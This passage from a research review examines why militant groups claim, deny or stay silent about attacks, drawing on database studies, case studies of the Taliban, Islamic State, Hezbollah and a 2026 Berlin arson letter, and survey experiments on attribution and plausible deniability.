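They also looked at attacks that more than one group claimed. Their theory predicts that rivals will compete for credit for military attacks in particular. Among claimed attacks with the necessary information, 34 of 226 attacks on military and government targets had competing claims (15 percent), compared with 40 of 439 attacks on civilians (9 percent). Abrahms and Conrad report a p-value below 0.01 for this difference, but a standard test on those counts gives about 0.02. These 665 attacks are also less than a quarter of the claimed attacks in their sample. The result fits the idea that military attacks bring more prestige, but it is much less certain than the gap in claim rates.

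### Suicide attacks and death tolls

The clearest finding across the databases is that groups claim suicide attacks more often than other attacks. Wright found that the odds of a claim were about four times as high for suicide attacks as for other attacks, and that this effect was almost the same before and after 11 September 2001. According to Wright, suicide tactics were also the best single predictor of a claim in Hoffman's Israeli data.

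Min estimated that an otherwise typical attack in South Asia in 2010 had a 6 percent chance of being claimed if it used ordinary tactics and a 14 percent chance if it used a suicide attacker. Suicide attacks were still more likely to be claimed when he excluded Iraq, Afghanistan, India and Pakistan, which together accounted for more than half of the attacks in his data.

These results support the costly-signalling theory, but groups might also claim suicide attacks because such attacks are easier to trace. The attacker's body might help investigators identify the group, and a group that expects to be identified anyway has less to lose by claiming. Kearns's findings give some evidence against this explanation. If suicide attacks were easier to trace, unclaimed ones should be attributed to a group more often, but Kearns found that suicide attacks increased claims and not attributions.

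Deaths matter much less in practice. In Min's main model, about 50 deaths double the odds of a claim, but more than 75 percent of attacks in the GTD since 1998 killed two people or fewer. Abrahms and Conrad found an effect of similar size in their large samples, but no significant effect once they included group characteristics. A high death toll may therefore partly indicate which group attacked, since some groups both kill more people and claim more often.

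The studies conflict on whether a high death toll makes claims more common when the target is civilian. Kearns found that it made claims more common and attributions less common. Abrahms and Conrad also tested the combination of a civilian target and a high death toll, and found no significant effect in any version of their model. Min reported in a footnote that claims became less common as casualties rose in attacks on private citizens and property.

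Kearns's three-way outcome doesn't explain the conflict, because splitting the unclaimed attacks into two categories doesn't change the share that are claimed. A yes/no study of the same attacks should also have found more claims. The split may explain why attributions fell, since an attack that investigators would have attributed no longer counts as attributed once a group claims it.

The difference in years is a likelier explanation. The data used in Min and in Abrahms and Conrad end in 2011, while Kearns's continue to 2016. The GTD contains about 93,000 attacks for 2005 to 2016 but only about 32,000 for 1998 to 2011, so roughly two-thirds of its attacks from Kearns's period took place after the other studies end. In those later years, the Islamic State openly claimed mass killings of civilians, including the November 2015 Paris attacks. One very active organization with an unusual policy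 of claiming such attacks could have changed the worldwide pattern.

The definitions of civilians also differ. Min's footnote concerns private citizens and their property, a narrower category than Abrahms and Conrad's. A reasonable test would apply one definition to the years before and after 2011. Until someone does that, it isn't safe to generalize that groups hide massacres or that they advertise them.

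### Competition between groups

The results on competition look even more contradictory. *Time is of the Essence* (2023) compares Canada, where one organization had a near-monopoly on violence in the 1960s and 1970s, with Ireland, where groups competed internally and with each other.

| Study | Measure of competition | Association with claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | Number of active groups | More claims |
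| Wright | GTD code for a confused multiparty conflict | Fewer claims |
| Min | At least two groups named in the country that year | More claims |
| Abrahms and Conrad | GTD code for multiparty conflict | Fewer claims; no effect with group characteristics included |
| Abrahms and Conrad | Number of active groups | No effect; more claims with group characteristics included |
| Kearns | Competitive environment | More claims, no change in attributions |
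| *Time is of the Essence* | Canada compared with Ireland | No effect |

Most of the disagreement follows how researchers measure competition. Those who count groups tend to find that competition increases claims, and those who use the GTD's multiparty code tend to find the reverse. This holds even within Israel, where Hoffman counted groups and found a strong positive effect, while Wright applied the GTD code to 182 attacks and got a negative but statistically insignificant coefficient.

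The multiparty code is a poor measure of competition because coders used it when the situation was too confused to work out who was responsible. A claim helps remove that confusion, so claimed attacks were less likely to get the code. Some of the negative association between the code and claiming therefore results from the coding rule. The GTD's compilers later removed the field because they had recorded it inconsistently.

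Counting groups can create the opposite error. Min called a country competitive in a given year if the GTD linked attacks there to at least two groups. But claims are one of the main ways groups' names get into the GTD, so a second group's claim can itself make a country count as competitive. Abrahms and Conrad's count has a similar problem because the researchers who compiled it also relied on the GTD. Hoffman's estimate may be less affected because the Palestinian groups were well known from other sources.

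Min's measure of competition also barely varies, because it classifies 92 percent of the attacks in his data as occurring in competitive settings. Groups claimed 13 percent of those attacks and 12 percent of the rest. A clear effect appears only when he compares attacks within the same region and year.

Kearns's finding is harder to dismiss because only claims rose in crowded conflicts. If those conflicts simply attracted more reporters and investigators, attributions should have risen too. Groups seem to respond to rivals in some places, with Israel the best documented, but the evidence for a worldwide effect is weak.

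*Time is of the Essence*, which used claims recorded from newspaper articles, found that new groups claimed more, presumably because they had no reputation to rely on. That fits the al-Nusra Front's early claims in Syria. It could also distort the results of studies of competition, because a country where groups are multiplying has many new groups.

### Governments, elections and earlier claims

Of Min's two predictions about political systems, the U-shape fit the data better, with the fewest claims in partly democratic states. On a scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic), his coefficients imply that the odds of a claim are nearly seven times as high at the democratic end as in the middle, and nearly four times as high at the autocratic end as in the middle.

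Min attributes this to provocation, but the autocratic half of the U could also come from gaps in press coverage. An unclaimed pipe bomb in a closed dictatorship may never appear in foreign news, while an attack that a group announces on its website might. The database would then show a high share of claimed attacks for that country even if its groups rarely claimed anything. Min doubts that reporting bias is a serious problem, because groups that want attention can contact foreign news agencies or publish claims themselves. That helps explain how claims get out of closed countries, but it doesn't address the unclaimed attacks that go unreported.

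Abrahms and Conrad found no significant effect of state repression, and Wright found none across all countries for the rule of law, government accountability, stability or political terror. These results don't contradict Min's, because both studies tested for a steady rise or fall, and such a test can miss a U-shape. Wright did find strong effects within some regions, but they deserve almost no weight. The North American estimate is based on three countries and the East Asian one on four, and each model has as many coefficients as countries, so it would fit any data perfectly.

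In the week before a national election, the probability of a claim for Min's typical attack fell from 6.0 to 3.8 percent, as the theory of spoiling predicts. It rose to 12.7 percent if another claimed attack had occurred within the previous week. Min had predicted this rise too, but it may only mean that groups in some countries habitually claim attacks. In Israel, where groups claim most attacks, nearly every attack will follow a recent claim. Min compared attacks within regions, not within countries, so this difference between countries would still affect his results.

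### Ideology and tactics

The regressions don't support the idea that religious groups keep quiet because God is their audience. In Abrahms and Conrad's models, Islamist groups were slightly more likely to claim attacks than other groups, but the margin of error was about as large as the estimate. Wright found that religious motives strongly reduced claims in North America, but the GTD had no code for religious motives, so he used attacks on abortion clinics as a proxy. His result rests on only 17 such attacks and is better evidence about opponents of abortion than about religion.

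Min found few claims for attacks on mosques, churches and other religious sites. He attributed this partly to attackers wanting divine approval more than popular support. The effect was small and not statistically significant once he removed Iraq, Afghanistan, India and Pakistan from the data, so it may reflect the sectarian conflicts in those countries.

Mahmut Cengiz's article in Small Wars Journal gives more recent figures by ideology. They are simple percentages, without controls for target or country.

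| Ideology | Share of attacks claimed, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|
| Anarchist | 77.1% |
| Iran-backed | 37.4% |
| Jihadist | 29.5% |
| Ethnonationalist | 20.2% |
| Left-wing | 19.0% |
| Right-wing | 11.1% |

The jihadist rate is higher than the ethnonationalist one, which is evidence against Min's prediction that separatists claim more than jihadists do. Cengiz supports the prediction by citing two separatist groups in Pakistan. The Baloch Liberation Front claimed 95.1 percent of its attacks, and the Baloch Liberation Army claimed 86.1 percent. But if separatist aims generally led to claims, the ethnonationalist average should be much higher than 20 percent.

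Groups with the same ideology also differ a great deal in how often they claim attacks. The Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan claimed 51.2 percent of its attacks, while its branch in Mozambique claimed 20.9 percent. Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which is also Islamist, claimed 86.4 percent. Local circumstances seem to matter at least as much as what a group believes.

The differences between tactics are smaller. Groups claimed 23.2 percent of coordinated attacks (such as simultaneous strikes on several sites), 19.5 percent of ordinary shootings and bombings, and 15.4 percent of covert attacks (such as mines and sabotage). The rate for "trauma" tactics was 17.7 percent, which Cengiz takes as a sign that groups using intimate violence care more about intimidation than credit. But that category combines suicide attacks with kidnappings, stabbings and executions, so its average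 could easily hide the strong effect of suicide attacks in the regressions.

### Why groups' claim rates are probably too high

Calculating a group's claim rate requires knowing which attacks it carried out. This creates a selection problem, because the group responsible is usually identified through a claim. Min's data show how large the problem is.

| | No group named | Group named | Share with a named group |
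|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed | 89 | 3,361 | 97% |
| Unclaimed | 14,961 | 8,345 | 36% |

A claimed attack is nearly three times as likely as an unclaimed one to be attributed to a group. In an extreme case, if investigators could link attacks to a group only through its claims, the group's recorded claim rate would be 100 percent, however many other attacks it had carried out without claiming them.

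The figures by ideology have the same weakness, since coders can seldom judge the ideology behind an attack when they don't know who did it. If an anarchist burns a police car and leaves no message, coders may never record the attack as anarchist. This could account for part of the 77 percent, though anarchists may well like to publish communiqués too.

Min acknowledges that groups' true claim rates may be lower than those in the GTD, and his figures for Pakistan allow a rough estimate of how much lower. Groups claimed 10 percent of the attacks there, and the GTD lists a perpetrator for 27.5 percent. If every claimed attack has a listed perpetrator, so do about 19 percent of the unclaimed ones (17.5 out of 90). For each unclaimed attack attributed to a group, there may be about four more that nobody has linked to it.

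If this ratio is the same for every group in the country, the Baloch Republican Army's 7 recorded unclaimed attacks become 36, its claimed attacks stay at 40, and its claim rate falls from 85 to 53 percent. The same correction can be made for Tehrik-i-Taliban Pakistan (TTP), which fights the Pakistani government, and for the Afghan Taliban's attacks inside Pakistan.

| Group | Claimed | Recorded unclaimed | Recorded claim rate | Corrected claim rate |
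|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baloch Republican Army | 40 | 7 | 85% | 53% |
| TTP | 106 | 75 | 59% | 22% |
| Afghan Taliban in Pakistan | 64 | 304 | 17% | 4% |

The corrected rates are probably too low, because the correction assigns every unexplained attack to known groups in proportion, and individuals and obscure groups must have carried out some of them. The Baloch group's attacks on gas pipelines in its home province may also be easier to recognize as its work than a bombing in a city market. The true rates probably lie between the two columns.

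The order of the three groups stays the same, so comparisons between groups may be right even if the percentages are wrong, but only if investigators are about equally good at identifying each group's unclaimed attacks. It would take a large difference in identification to produce a gap between 85 and 17 percent, but a small one could produce the gap between 51 percent for one branch of the Islamic State and 45 percent for another.

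### Group size and the motives of leaders

Abrahms and Conrad found that each step up a four-step scale of group size cut the odds of a claim by more than half. This fits their theory about delegation, but it also fits the alternative that small groups claim more attacks to look strong. To separate the two explanations, they used state sponsorship as another measure of strength. It had no consistent effect, which they took as support for their theory. The test is fairly weak because a small group with a foreign sponsor may still need to advertise itself.

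Mistaken attributions could also produce the effect. When nobody claims an attack, the police may blame the best-known group in the area. Min suspects that this happens where one organization dominates, as the FARC did in Colombia and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. The GTD lists a group for 85 percent of the attacks in Colombia and 83 percent of those in Sri Lanka, although groups claimed only 7 and 5 percent. If some of these attributions are wrong, unclaimed attacks by others are being counted as the work of large groups, which lowers those groups' claim rates. This error would affect famous groups most, and it runs in the opposite direction to the selection problem.

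None of the databases records who ordered an attack or who decided to stay silent about it. Abrahms and Conrad's regressions can show that groups claim attacks on civilians less often, but the inference that leaders disapproved of the unclaimed attacks still relies on the theory.

Coders can also learn an attack's motive from the claim itself. Wright found that politically motivated attacks had nearly four times the odds of being claimed. But a claim often explains why the group attacked, so coders may have recorded a political motive because they had read one in the claim. Wright recognized this problem and pointed out that most unclaimed attacks were also coded as political. By his figures, coders recorded a political motive for 98 percent of claimed attacks and 92 percent of unclaimed ones. Learning the motive from a communiqué in even a small share of cases could account for that difference.

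### Whether claiming shortens a group's life

These studies all treat the claim as the outcome, but Avdan, Hoffman and Onder treat it as a possible cause of a group's collapse in *Fame or Folly*, a 2025 conference paper. They expect groups that often claim attacks to survive for less time, especially in countries with advanced communications. Good networks carry a claim to more people, but they also help the government find whoever sent it. In their work on press freedom, Avdan and Hoffman also predicted that the effect of better technology on claims is nonlinear because governments use the technology too.

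If the hypothesis is right, claiming an attack increases the punishment S in the simple model of the choice, which favours silence. The conference abstract describes the hypothesis and data on 409 groups but gives no estimates.

The selection problem could make the hypothesis look true even if claiming attacks does a group no harm. A group that collapses after claiming one bombing enters the data as a short-lived group that claims, but a group that collapses after one unclaimed bombing probably never gets a name. The silent groups in the data are mostly those that lasted long enough for investigators to recognize them, so silent groups would seem to live longer. A convincing test would have to follow groups that investigators already knew about and check whether a change in how often they claimed attacks came before a change in their chances of survival.

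## What case studies of armed groups add

Case studies can sometimes show who decided to stay silent about an attack and whose reaction worried them, because leaders write rules for their fighters and a group's own publications occasionally contradict each other. But researchers tend to choose famous groups that left many documents, so case studies are more useful for learning how groups decide whether to claim attacks than for estimating how often they do.

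### The Taliban's civilian victims

Abrahms and Conrad used the Afghan Taliban to examine their theory that leaders disown subordinates who attack civilians. Between 2001 and 2011 the Taliban claimed 42 percent of its attacks on military and government targets but only 27 percent of its attacks on civilians. Both rates were more than twice the corresponding worldwide rates.

The leaders also put their position in writing, in a code of conduct issued in 2006, with later versions in 2009 and 2010. The first version barred anyone who had killed civilians during the jihad from joining the movement. In the 2010 version, the leaders told fighters to take great care to spare ordinary people in suicide attacks. An office investigated violations. Some offenders lost their rank, and the worst cases went to senior leaders, including the Taliban's founder, Mullah Omar, for sentencing.

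However, the leaders defined civilians more narrowly than the researchers did. Their list of permitted targets included contractors working for foreign forces. Abrahms and Conrad count private businesses as civilian targets, so they could count an attack on a contractor as an attack on a civilian target even though the leaders approved of it. Some of the 27 percent may be attacks of this kind.

On 29 May 2013, attackers struck the Red Cross office in Jalalabad. The Taliban's leaders denied being behind the attack and said they did not support such attacks. Abrahms and Conrad treat it as the work of fighters who defied orders. But the leaders would have issued the same denial if they had approved the attack and regretted the publicity, or if somebody else had carried it out. Abrahms and Conrad give no evidence about who ordered it, so readers can't tell from the denial which of these happened.

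Across all their attacks, the Taliban may also have hit civilians by mistake. The United Nations counted 8,614 civilian casualties in Afghanistan in 2013 and attributed 6,374 of them to the Taliban, and Abrahms and Conrad mention in a footnote that most of the group's attacks on civilians were accidental. If a fighter buries a bomb meant for an army patrol and it kills a family in a minibus, he hasn't disobeyed anyone, but his leaders have as much reason to keep quiet as if he had.

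An example from another war shows how little disobedience matters to the choice to claim or deny an attack. In July 2014 Russian-backed insurgents in eastern Ukraine boasted on social media that they had shot down a Ukrainian army cargo plane. The plane was Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, with almost 300 people on board, and when the insurgents learned who the victims were, their leaders immediately denied any involvement.

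Some evidence suggests that Taliban leaders had trouble controlling their fighters. The International Crisis Group, an organization that studies conflicts, reported that the leaders struggled to exert authority over field commanders. General John Allen, who commanded the US-led coalition, thought that the people planning roadside bombs and attacks on civilians were isolated from senior leaders. Abrahms and Conrad also say that captured documents confirm that the leaders privately disliked attacks on civilians, but the research they cite is about al-Qaida's documents, which are weaker evidence of what the Taliban thought.

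Punishments would be better evidence, because a leader who secretly wanted an attack has little reason to punish the people who carried it out. Abrahms and Conrad describe the Taliban's disciplinary system but don't connect any punishment to an attack that the leaders denied. Their examples from other groups are more specific. The Kurdistan Workers' Party reportedly sentenced members to 24 years in prison over an attack on civilians in the Turkish province of Batman. In 2015 the al-Nusra Front put several members on trial for killing 20 Druze villagers in Syria.

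The Taliban's claims for attacks on civilians also fit the theory poorly. After gunmen shot 27 labourers in October 2008, a spokesman said the dead were soldiers travelling in ordinary clothes. When a suicide bomber killed nine civilians in Kajaki in 2012, the leaders said he had killed 17 troops. The Taliban wanted credit for these attacks but lied about the victims. A database would record both as claimed attacks on civilians, so the 27 percent overstates how often the Taliban admitted to killing civilians.

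The 42 percent may be too high for a different reason. Taliban leaders sometimes claimed attacks that the Haqqani network, an allied group, carried out on Afghan and NATO bases. Under the GTD's coding rules, some of these may appear in the data as claimed Taliban attacks. These claims fit the idea that leaders want credit for military attacks, but if the data include them, the gap between 42 and 27 percent doesn't come only from how leaders treated attacks by their own fighters.

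The Taliban record is good evidence that leaders did not want the public to connect them with civilian deaths, but much weaker evidence that disobedient fighters caused most of those deaths.

Leaders can also admit an attack while rejecting the people who carried it out. When the Taliban could not plausibly deny an attack on civilians, its leaders usually blamed "rogue elements". Al-Qaida's leaders have increasingly apologized in public for such attacks, especially when the victims were Muslims. If researchers code claims only as yes or no, they either record an apology the same way as a boast or miss it.

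### New groups in Canada and Ireland

The Taliban was already famous in 2001, so it didn't need to claim attacks to make its name known. New groups aren't yet well known, and *Time is of the Essence* tested whether groups claim attacks less often as they become better known.

The study's second prediction was that a group with a monopoly on violence would claim fewer of its attacks over time, because nobody else could be responsible, while a group with competitors would keep claiming them, especially if the competitors attacked in a similar style. Canada was the near-monopoly case and Ireland the competitive one. The author added a record of claims to a database of Canadian incidents and compared it with data on victims of domestic terrorism.

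The study confirmed the newcomer effect but found no effect of competition. This null result is more informative than most because the author chose cases where competition was especially likely to matter. If rivalry leads groups to claim attacks anywhere, it should have done so in Ireland. But Canada and Ireland differed in many other ways, and one of those differences could have hidden an effect of competition.

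The simple model of the choice offers one possible explanation for the newcomer effect. At q = 0.8 in the earlier example, an actor that gets half the credit when others identify it (g = 0.5) claims the attack, because staying silent would lose it 2.4 in credit and reduce its expected punishment by only 2. If a better-known group has g = 0.7, it would lose only 1.76 in credit and so do better by staying silent, even though the punishment and the chance of identification are the same.

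But the selection problem in the databases could produce part of the newcomer effect. A new group often enters the data through its first claim. Once police know of the group, they start attributing unclaimed attacks to it, and its recorded claim rate falls even if its behaviour stays the same. The effect is still plausible, but this problem makes its size uncertain.

### How the Islamic State adopted other people's attacks

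The Islamic State declared Western civilians legitimate targets, so its leaders had little reason to hide attacks on them. The leaders often had difficulty finding out whether an attack had anything to do with the group. *Caliphate Soldiers and Lone Actors* (2019), by an analyst at Europol, the EU's police agency, examines 48 incidents in Western countries between the Brussels bombings of March 2016 and the end of 2018. By the analyst's count, the group mentioned 12 of these without claiming responsibility, which leaves 36 that it claimed.

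In May 2016 Islamic State urged its supporters in the West to attack at home instead of trying to join it in Syria or Iraq. Leaders normally recruit and instruct an attacker beforehand. Under the new policy, a person could attack first, and the leaders would then decide whether to reward him, usually after his death, with the title "soldier of the caliphate".

An internal apparatus called "external security" was in charge of attacks abroad. According to former members, the group's media needed approval from external security before reporting on these attacks. The claims of responsibility then appeared in several outlets with different audiences.

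| Outlet | Who ran it | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership statements | The central leadership | The widest possible public, for selected attacks |
| Amaq, a news agency | Staff reporting to the leader's executive council | News media and the public, as quickly as possible |
| *al-Naba'*, an Arabic weekly | The central media department | Members and people living under the group's rule |
| *Dabiq*, later *Rumiyah*, magazines | A foreign-language media centre, probably supervised by external security | Supporters abroad |

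The group could therefore claim an attack to one audience and not to another. In August 2016 a man with a machete injured two police officers in Charleroi, Belgium. Amaq and *al-Naba'* both claimed the attack, but *Rumiyah* left it out, probably because its editors did not think it was a good example for supporters in Europe. The editors were less demanding the next year. Two failed attacks in Paris and Brussels in June 2017 went unclaimed until *Rumiyah* honoured the attackers more than three weeks later. The analyst suggests that Western supporters may have complained about the silence.

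### What an Islamic State claim was worth

The Islamic State claimed both attacks it had planned and attacks by people who only admired it. *Analysis of ISIS’s Claims of Responsibility for Terrorist Attacks Carried Out Abroad*, by the Israeli research centre ITIC, compared 22 claims from June 2016 to June 2017 to see whether the wording differed between the two. Most claims were short, used stock phrases and gave few details. ITIC associates these with attacks by sympathizers, where the claim's writer knew little about the attack and had reason to hide that. Longer, more detailed claims in classical Arabic usually followed attacks that the group had planned.

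ITIC found only four long claims, and three of them were for attacks in Cairo, Istanbul and Tehran. A long claim may therefore be as much a sign that the attack took place in a Muslim country as that it was planned in advance. The fourth long claim followed the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, for which the group also issued a leadership statement. Later that year it issued leadership statements for three more Western attacks, including the mass shooting in Las Vegas, which investigators did not link to the group. By then an elaborate claim was no longer a reliable sign that the group had directed the attack.

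For a while the group had a good record of claiming attacks truthfully. The journalist Rukmini Callimachi told The Independent that it had been "surprisingly disciplined" and that the only attacks in the West it had claimed were ones it had directed, enabled or inspired. ITIC judged most of the claims it studied broadly true, although it considered one about an attack in Jerusalem in June 2017 false. After an arson attack in Malmö in 2016, a contact of the group allegedly asked the attacker for a statement because Amaq would not publish a claim without one.

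This standard of accuracy is easy to meet, however, because "inspired" covers so much. Omar Mateen swore allegiance to the Islamic State in an emergency call while he was killing 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in June 2016. Amaq claimed the attack about twelve hours later, but according to the Moshe Dayan Center's *Post Facto Jihad*, no evidence had emerged that he was ever in direct contact with the group. The National Interest lists the attack as unclaimed by the group. Researchers could code it differently depending on whether they accepted Amaq's announcement as a claim by the Islamic State.

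The Las Vegas claim failed even this loose test. On the night of 1 October 2017 a gunman killed 59 people at a concert. Within hours Amaq announced that he was a soldier of the Islamic State, then that he had converted to Islam months earlier. A leadership statement followed in less than an hour. *Caliphate Soldiers and Lone Actors* finds no sign of a jihadist motive and suggests that the group may have picked up rumours from right-wing commentators in the United States. People under the group's rule had little access to outside news, so a false claim could impress them at little risk.

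The group claimed only one more Western attack that year. It did not claim an attempted bombing in New York in December, although police reported that the attacker had called himself its soldier. The Europol analyst concludes that the group had recognized Las Vegas as a communications disaster. That may be right, but the group was also losing territory in Syria that autumn and probably had to relocate its media staff, which could have reduced its claims anyway.

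By 2018 different parts of the group were working from different information. After a man stabbed people in Melbourne in November, Amaq called him an Islamic State fighter, citing a "security source". Days later *al-Naba'* wrote that it had learned of the attack from the media. In December Amaq claimed a shooting in Strasbourg on the same day that *al-Naba'* reported it as ordinary foreign news, with police still chasing the attacker. Abrahms and Conrad are right that a group is not a single decision-maker, but here the division was between central offices rather than between leaders and disobedient fighters.

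The Islamic State also sometimes stayed silent about attacks that others attributed to it. A 2023 opinion column in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, contrasts the group's haste to claim attacks in the West with its caution in Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Nobody claimed the June 2016 attack on Istanbul's airport, which killed 45 people, though officials strongly suspected the Islamic State. Turkey then launched an offensive against the group in northern Syria. Six months after the airport attack, the group issued a long claim for a massacre at an Istanbul nightclub and accused Turkey of defending the cross. A plausible explanation is that the group had stayed silent to avoid a war with Turkey and no longer had that reason once the offensive began.

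### Hezbollah's selective silence

Hezbollah has also been selective about which attacks it claims. The National Interest reports that the group had claimed about half of 92 attacks between 1998 and March 2014. It tended to acknowledge attacks on Israeli soldiers, which pleased its supporters, but said nothing about attacks in Bahrain in 2012 that observers widely attributed to it. According to the article, Hezbollah stayed silent because a claim would have angered some of the governments that sponsored it.

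This could explain why researchers have struggled to find a consistent effect of state sponsorship. If a sponsor objects only to certain attacks, its client may claim a large share of its attacks overall and still stay silent about those that would embarrass the sponsor. A regression that compares sponsored groups with unsponsored ones would not detect this pattern.

But the Bahrain attacks differed from those on Israeli soldiers in more than their effect on sponsors. They took place in another country, and Hezbollah's supporters had less reason to celebrate them. Hezbollah may have stayed silent for its own benefit, or it may not have carried out the Bahrain attacks. A better test of the sponsor's influence would compare similar attacks before and after the sponsor's interests changed.

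### A disputed letter in Berlin

On 3 January 2026 a fire destroyed power cables near the Lichterfelde power station in south-west Berlin. About 45,000 households and more than 2,200 businesses lost electricity in what OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, describes as the city's longest outage since 1945. The next day a letter appeared under the name Volcano Group, which far-left arsonists in the region have used since 2011. The writers said they were attacking the fossil-fuel industry and cutting off power to the rulers.

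According to Net.hr's *'Vulkanska grupa' sabotirala europsku metropolu*, which relays reporting by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, Berlin's police found the letter credible because its writers knew details of the cable bridge and of how the arsonists had set the fire. The federal interior ministry, however, said that the letter's authenticity had not been conclusively established.

Some of the doubts concerned how the letter was delivered. TVN24's *Blackout w Berlinie. Spekulacje o rosyjskim tropie w niemieckich mediach* summarizes a report in the newspaper Tagesspiegel that earlier letters had appeared on far-left websites, while the new one went to several media organizations, in one case through a broadcaster's contact form. Net.hr reports that the new letter also appeared on a far-left platform, so its delivery may have been less unusual than Tagesspiegel suggested.

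Other doubts concerned the language. Andrea Schlüter, an AI expert who works with translation tools, thought parts of the text had not originally been in German. The text also contained misspellings of the names of Berlin's deputy mayor, Franziska Giffey, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, that some readers traced to Russian. This led to speculation that Russia was behind the attack. People in security circles called that possible but unlikely, and the newspaper Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung found the linguistic arguments unconvincing.

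The police's evidence and the linguistic evidence don't necessarily conflict. Knowledge of the site suggests that whoever wrote the claim took part in the arson or had contact with someone who did. It doesn't show that they belonged to the group behind the earlier Volcano letters, since anyone can sign a letter with that name, and it doesn't rule out a foreign state paying or steering them. The evidence that the claim came from the arsonists is fairly strong. The evidence linking them to the earlier group is weaker and rests mainly on similarities of style that an imitator could copy.

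The letter also shows that people can claim an attack and win attention for their cause without exposing anyone to punishment. The earlier letters used changing names, often those of Icelandic volcanoes, and Berlin's police admitted in an internal document that they did not know how many people were involved. In the simple model, a claim brings the full punishment, but this is wrong for people who can claim under a name that nobody can trace to them.

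Six months after the fire, Germany's federal criminal police had checked hundreds of tips without a breakthrough, according to *Halbes Jahr nach Stromausfall in Berlin* (Koch-Klaucke, 2026). In September, a supposed lone attacker claimed responsibility by letter for an attack on a substation at the Jänschwalde power station in Brandenburg. Police again had to check whether the letter was genuine, according to RTL's *Bekennerschreiben nach Angriff auf Umspannwerk aufgetaucht* (2026).

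## How audiences react in survey experiments

Databases and case studies can't easily show how a claim changes the reaction to an attack, because attackers choose which attacks to claim. If governments retaliate more after claimed attacks, the claims may have provoked the retaliation, or groups may tend to claim the kind of attack that provokes governments anyway. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning each respondent one of several versions of a story about an invented attack. The versions differ in one detail, such as whether the accused group claims responsibility. The people who read each version are alike on average, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from that detail.

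Only one of these experiments tests both denial and silence, so the results of the others are not interchangeable.

### What targets and onlookers believe

An attacker that wants concessions needs its target to know who it is, but would prefer everyone else to stay unsure. Targets and onlookers do sometimes disagree about who was responsible. After attacks on oil tankers in the Gulf of Oman in 2019, the US government blamed Iran, while Japan and Germany said the evidence was insufficient. Theories of covert communication attribute such disagreements to the target's secret intelligence. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, propose that anger contributes too. Angry people feel more certain, want someone to blame and discount evidence that doesn't fit, and targets are usually angrier than onlookers. The paper compares targets to a murder victim's family, who are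 often surer of the defendant's guilt than the jury is.

In a December 2019 survey experiment, 402 US adults read about a terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties and saw a photograph of a wrecked building. In the story, intelligence agencies and the media pointed to the Sons of Freedom, an invented group that wanted foreign troops out of its invented homeland, Ruritania. The attack hit either "your country" or a foreign one, and the group either claimed it or neither claimed nor denied it. Respondents chose a culprit from a list and said how confident they were.

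When the group was silent, 51 percent of people in the target country named the Sons of Freedom and were at least somewhat confident in that answer, compared with 34 percent of onlookers. The figures for the claimed attack can be worked out from the regression results in the article's *Online Appendix*.

| | Group claimed the attack | Group was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent's own country attacked | about 54% | 51% |
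| Foreign country attacked | about 54% | 34% |

Silence reduced confident attribution by about 20 percentage points among onlookers but by only 2 or 3 among targets, so it seems to protect an attacker mainly from onlookers. Even when the group took responsibility and the intelligence agencies agreed, nearly half of the respondents did not confidently name it as the attacker. The simple model would therefore be more realistic if q (the chance of identification without a claim) were higher for the target than for onlookers, and if a claim earned less than full credit.

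These estimates are imprecise because only about 100 people read each version. The 17-point gap between targets and onlookers has a margin of error of roughly 14 points. The gap was 18 points larger for the unclaimed attack than for the claimed one, but that difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. The list of culprits may also have contributed to the gap. People in the target country could blame "your own government", while onlookers could blame the foreign country itself, and people probably suspect a foreign government of staging an attack more readily than their own.

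Anger explains only part of the gap. In the target country, 33 percent of respondents chose anger as the best description of their feelings, compared with 20 percent of onlookers. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, and found that anger accounted for about 4 of the 17 points. They also considered whether the gap arose because targets paid more attention, but targets did not spend significantly longer on the survey.

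Even the figure of a quarter is less certain than the comparison of targets and onlookers, because the researchers randomized which country was attacked but couldn't randomize who got angry. They also asked about feelings last, since naming an emotion tends to weaken its influence on judgement. Deciding whom to blame may therefore have made some respondents angry.

Pischedda and colleagues conclude that a silent attacker can coerce its target while keeping plausible deniability with everyone else. This challenges Abrahms's view that anonymous attacks make little sense as coercion because the target can't comply. But respondents learned from the invented story both who the likely culprit was and what it wanted. A real government may have to work out both, and the experiment doesn't show how often governments would succeed.

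### What a denial does to coercion and retaliation

People can know who attacked them and still refuse to give in. Pischedda and Cheon (2023), in *Does plausible deniability work?*, directly measured willingness to comply in a survey of 854 US residents in May 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents read about a major explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied weapons to Ukraine. President Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the deliveries continued. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts thought Russia was the likely culprit but did not rule out an accident. Russia claimed responsibility in one version and denied it in the other.

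Respondents were less willing to stop the weapons deliveries when Russia denied responsibility for the explosion, so denial weakened Russia's leverage. It made no significant difference to support for retaliation, whether by an air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine or by war against Russian forces there.

Pischedda and Cheon, in *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond*, give several possible reasons for the lost leverage. Targets may not understand what the attacker wants, though that seems unlikely here, since Putin's warning had made it plain. They may take a deniable act as a sign that the attacker would not risk an open fight. Or they may doubt that an actor that lies about an attack would keep a promise to stop attacking. The possibility of an accident suggests another reason, since a denial makes an accident more believable and an accident gives targets no reason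 to make concessions. But doubt about whether there was an attack should also have lowered support for retaliation, so it can't easily explain both results.

Bloch and McManus (2024) found in *Denying the Obvious* that denials reduce support for retaliation. Their three experiments presented members of the US public with a scenario in which naval vessels attacked US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf and sank two. The accused country's foreign minister then either claimed responsibility or denied any involvement. In the first experiment, the evidence was that independent observers said the ships looked Iranian. In the second, the observers said they looked Qatari. In the third, Iran was again the accused country, but the evidence was much stronger: eyewitnesses, satellite images, intelligence from several governments, and reports by independent journalists that Iran's leaders had ordered the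 attack.

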